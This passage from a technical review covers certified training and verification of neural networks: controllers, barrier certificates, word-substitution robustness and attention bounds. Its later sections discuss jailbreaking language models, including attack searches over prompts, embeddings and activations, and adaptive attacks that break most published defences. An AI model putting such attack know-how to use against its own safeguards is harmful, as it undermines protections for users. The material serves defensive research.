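These experiments test splitting well but depth only weakly, because the drone controllers have a single hidden layer of eight neurons and their V is a quadratic formula rather than a network. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only low-dimensional systems, and suggest splitting on internal neurons to handle higher-dimensional ones. The guarantee also assumes that the equations describe the real machine, including its exact mass.

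### Safety, long horizons and the simpler alternative

A barrier certificate instead proves that a system starting in one set of states never enters an unsafe set. It is a function that is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and falling over time wherever it equals zero. No path can then lead from a starting state to an unsafe one.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) bounds all three conditions with zonotopes, the tilted shapes behind DeepZ. Its loss is sound, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold, and training can stop there. The method succeeded with all ten random seeds on each of 13 systems with two to nine dimensions. On an eight-dimensional system, FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in 80%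 of runs and took 47.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 second for the new method.

The paper describes FOSSIL as consistently slower, but its results show FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, in one case taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19. The perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network and splitting scheme for each system. With a purely linear network, every run failed on one two-dimensional system with exponential terms, so complicated dynamics can make even a low-dimensional problem hard.

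Some tasks require bounds over many steps. The horizon then acts like depth, because each step starts from the errors of the last. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) bounds all the states a robot could reach and penalises their spread during training. This gave much tighter bounds on a pushing task and a drone, with slightly worse ordinary performance. But when the drone controller's horizon was made five times as long, the bounds became infinite on 42% of test paths. Splitting reduced this to 24%. Shen and Chou also bounded a swarm of six drones with 72 state variables in 0.2 seconds, but there they analysed given equations rather than training a network on bounds. The Lyapunov property avoids long horizons because it needs only one step.

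For a machine with two inputs, training on attacks and verifying afterwards may be enough. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses PGD to find violations, trains on them, and then checks the result with a mixed-integer solver. Some of its networks make the Lyapunov function V positive by design, so only its decrease has to be proved. The paper tests the method on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle. The solver skips a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease approaches zero, so the proof shows that the system gets close to the target but not that it reaches it. CT-BaB is more attractive for six or more inputs, because verification after counterexample training can then take hours.

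### Turning word substitutions into a box

Text is made of separate words, so an attacker can't change it by a small ε. Two papers from 2019 apply interval training to text anyway. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues) lets an attacker replace each word with any of up to eight similar words. The median film review in its data then has 10^31 variants, too many to check one by one.

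A network represents each word as a list of numbers, its word vector. For each position in the text, Jia and colleagues take the lowest and highest values of each coordinate among the allowed words. These limits form a box, and ordinary interval propagation starts from this box.

The box also contains points that match no word. Suppose "film" is (0.2, 0.8) and "movie" is (0.6, 0.4). The smallest box around them includes (0.6, 0.8), which is neither word. A layer that outputs the sum and difference of the coordinates turns the words into (1, −0.6) and (1, 0.2), and the box shrinks to the line segment between them. Jia and colleagues therefore put a trainable layer before the box, so that training can arrange similar words in a way that gives tighter interval bounds.

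Their interval-trained models kept 75% accuracy under attack on film reviews, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on random substitutions. The 75% is not a certified accuracy, although they also proved robustness on a large share of the test examples. Interval training helped much less in judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy under attack was 75%, compared with 41% after ordinary training and 71% after training on random substitutions.

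If the attacker can change only a few words, a box around the whole text is larger than necessary, because it allows all the words to change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues use a simplex instead in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). They list every text with a single substitution and multiply each change by δ, the number of substitutions allowed. The simplex is the smallest convex shape around these points and the original text, and it contains every text with up to δ substitutions.

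Suppose a text has 100 words, one substitution raises a neuron in the first layer by 0.5, and the best substitution for each of the other 99 words raises it by 0.1. With three changes allowed, the true maximum increase is 0.7. The simplex gives a bound of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, while the box gives 0.5 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.4. The simplex's advantage applies only to the first layer, since Huang and colleagues use ordinary intervals after that. They trained shallow convolutional networks this way on synonyms and typing errors, and chose shallow ones because they are easier to verify.

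### What attention does to the bounds

Transformers, which now dominate language processing, combine words through attention. Each word gets a score, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the words' values. Jia and colleagues bound each weight by giving its own word the highest possible score and all the others the lowest:

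> highest weight of word c = e^(u_c) / ( e^(u_c) + Σ e^(l_j) ), with the sum over the other words.

This is the exact maximum for one weight if the scores can vary independently. The error appears when the network adds up the weighted words. With two words whose scores lie between −1 and 1, each weight can reach 0.88, so intervals allow a total weight of 1.76, even though the true total is always 1. With ten words, intervals allow a total of 4.5, so if every word has the value 1, the upper bound on their weighted average is 4.5 instead of 1. The scores are also products of two uncertain vectors, which adds further error, and a deep transformer repeats these steps in every layer.

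Jia and colleagues used intervals to train a model with attention, but only a small one. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT, a transformer with about 110 million parameters, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth. This is evidence against simply applying intervals to BERT, but it doesn't prove that no transformer of that size can have tight bounds. Pretraining probably makes the task harder because it produces useful weights without optimizing for tight bounds. Certified training would have to change those weights a great deal, and could lose what made them useful.

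Work on larger text models has therefore turned to randomised smoothing, which doesn't need bounds for each layer. The 2022 paper smooths the model's internal representation and reports certified accuracies of 76.45% on film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews, about seven points above the next best method on each. Smoothing can reduce ordinary accuracy considerably. The paper reports that it fell from 96% to 82% with SAFER, an earlier method that randomises the words themselves.

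*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) presents such methods as an alternative to interval training, which it describes as inapplicable to models that read characters or parts of words. That claim is too strong for characters, since Huang and colleagues trained character-level models using intervals. Interval training is harder to apply to parts of words, because a synonym may split into a different number of parts and shift the position of everything after it.

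### The largest networks trained on bounds

The largest network with a stated size that researchers in this literature trained on bounds is CNN7, which has over ten million parameters. Mao and colleagues also doubled its width, which at most roughly quadruples the parameter count. A language model with seven billion parameters is still more than a hundred times larger than the wider version.

Verification alone has been applied to larger networks. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports running a verifier on a network with 105.8 million parameters that plans aircraft loading, and obtaining proofs for four of ten problems. The paper doesn't describe the network as trained on bounds.

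Their other results make the experiment weak evidence about both interval training and the size of network that verifiers can handle. On MNIST, the share of images they certify for an interval-trained network rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at radius 0.08. It should fall as the radius grows, because a certificate also holds at smaller radii. They also conclude that interval training fails on CIFAR-10, with almost no images certified at a radius of about 2/255, where CTBENCH reports 55.99%.

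### Why refusing harmful requests has no usable bound

Developers want a language model to refuse harmful requests however someone words them. The output is the hardest part to formalise because no formula separates harmful from harmless text, so a verifier has no inequality to prove. A developer could require the answer to begin with a refusal, but a model can refuse in its first sentence and comply in the next. Using a second network to judge the answer gives an inequality, but the judge can make mistakes, so proving the inequality doesn't guarantee that the answer is harmless.

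The allowed inputs are almost as difficult to define. People can disguise a request by rewording it, translating it or spreading it over a conversation, and nobody can list all the ways. A narrower set is easy to define, such as every request followed by up to 20 arbitrary tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads). But if a token can be anything, its box has to contain the entire vocabulary, and the bounds are useless from the first layer. Even with a precise set and property, the bounds would have to stay tight enough to be useful through dozens of attention layers, and again for every token of the answer.

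Adversarial training can avoid all three problems because it needs only a way to search for damaging inputs and an example of the desired answer. Developers can search in three places:

- In the prompt itself, the attack looks for wording that gets a harmful answer. It finds inputs that a user could really send, but searching over separate tokens is slow.
- In the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, PGD works as it does on images and is much faster. The altered vectors usually match no real text.
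- In the internal activations, the attack changes values between layers, somewhat as COLT does.

COLT searches only within a region computed from the allowed inputs, but attacks on a language model's embeddings or activations have no such region. They can reach values that no prompt produces, and they can miss values that real prompts do produce. The resulting loss is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the worst case over real prompts.

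*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combined attacks on prompts with attacks on embeddings during training. Afterwards, at least one of several test attacks succeeded on under 20% of harmful requests, compared with over 50% for earlier defences. Training took about as long as with embedding attacks alone. This is a large improvement, but it has been shown only for the attacks tested.

Stronger attackers may succeed much more often. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Earlier image defences failed in the same way, so a developer should treat a low attack success rate as provisional and keep other safeguards in place.

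### Guarantees with a narrower scope

Some guarantees for language models are possible if they cover something simpler than refusal. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) gives one for a filter that screens prompts. The procedure removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs the filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags a harmful request, the procedure will also block that request followed by any text up to a fixed length. The guarantee doesn't cover reworded requests or requests that the filter misses.

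BEAVER (Suresh et al., 2025) bounds the probability that a model's answer satisfies a rule. Deshmukh and colleagues describe its scope as prefix-closed constraints, such as a ban on certain words, where no continuation can repair a partial answer that breaks the rule. BEAVER explores possible answers token by token and adds up their probabilities. If complete answers that obey the rule account for 60% of the probability, and partial answers that already break it account for 10%, the chance of obeying the rule is between 60% and 90%. More exploration narrows the range. This is a sound bound on a real language model, but it applies to one prompt at a time and to a model that is already trained.
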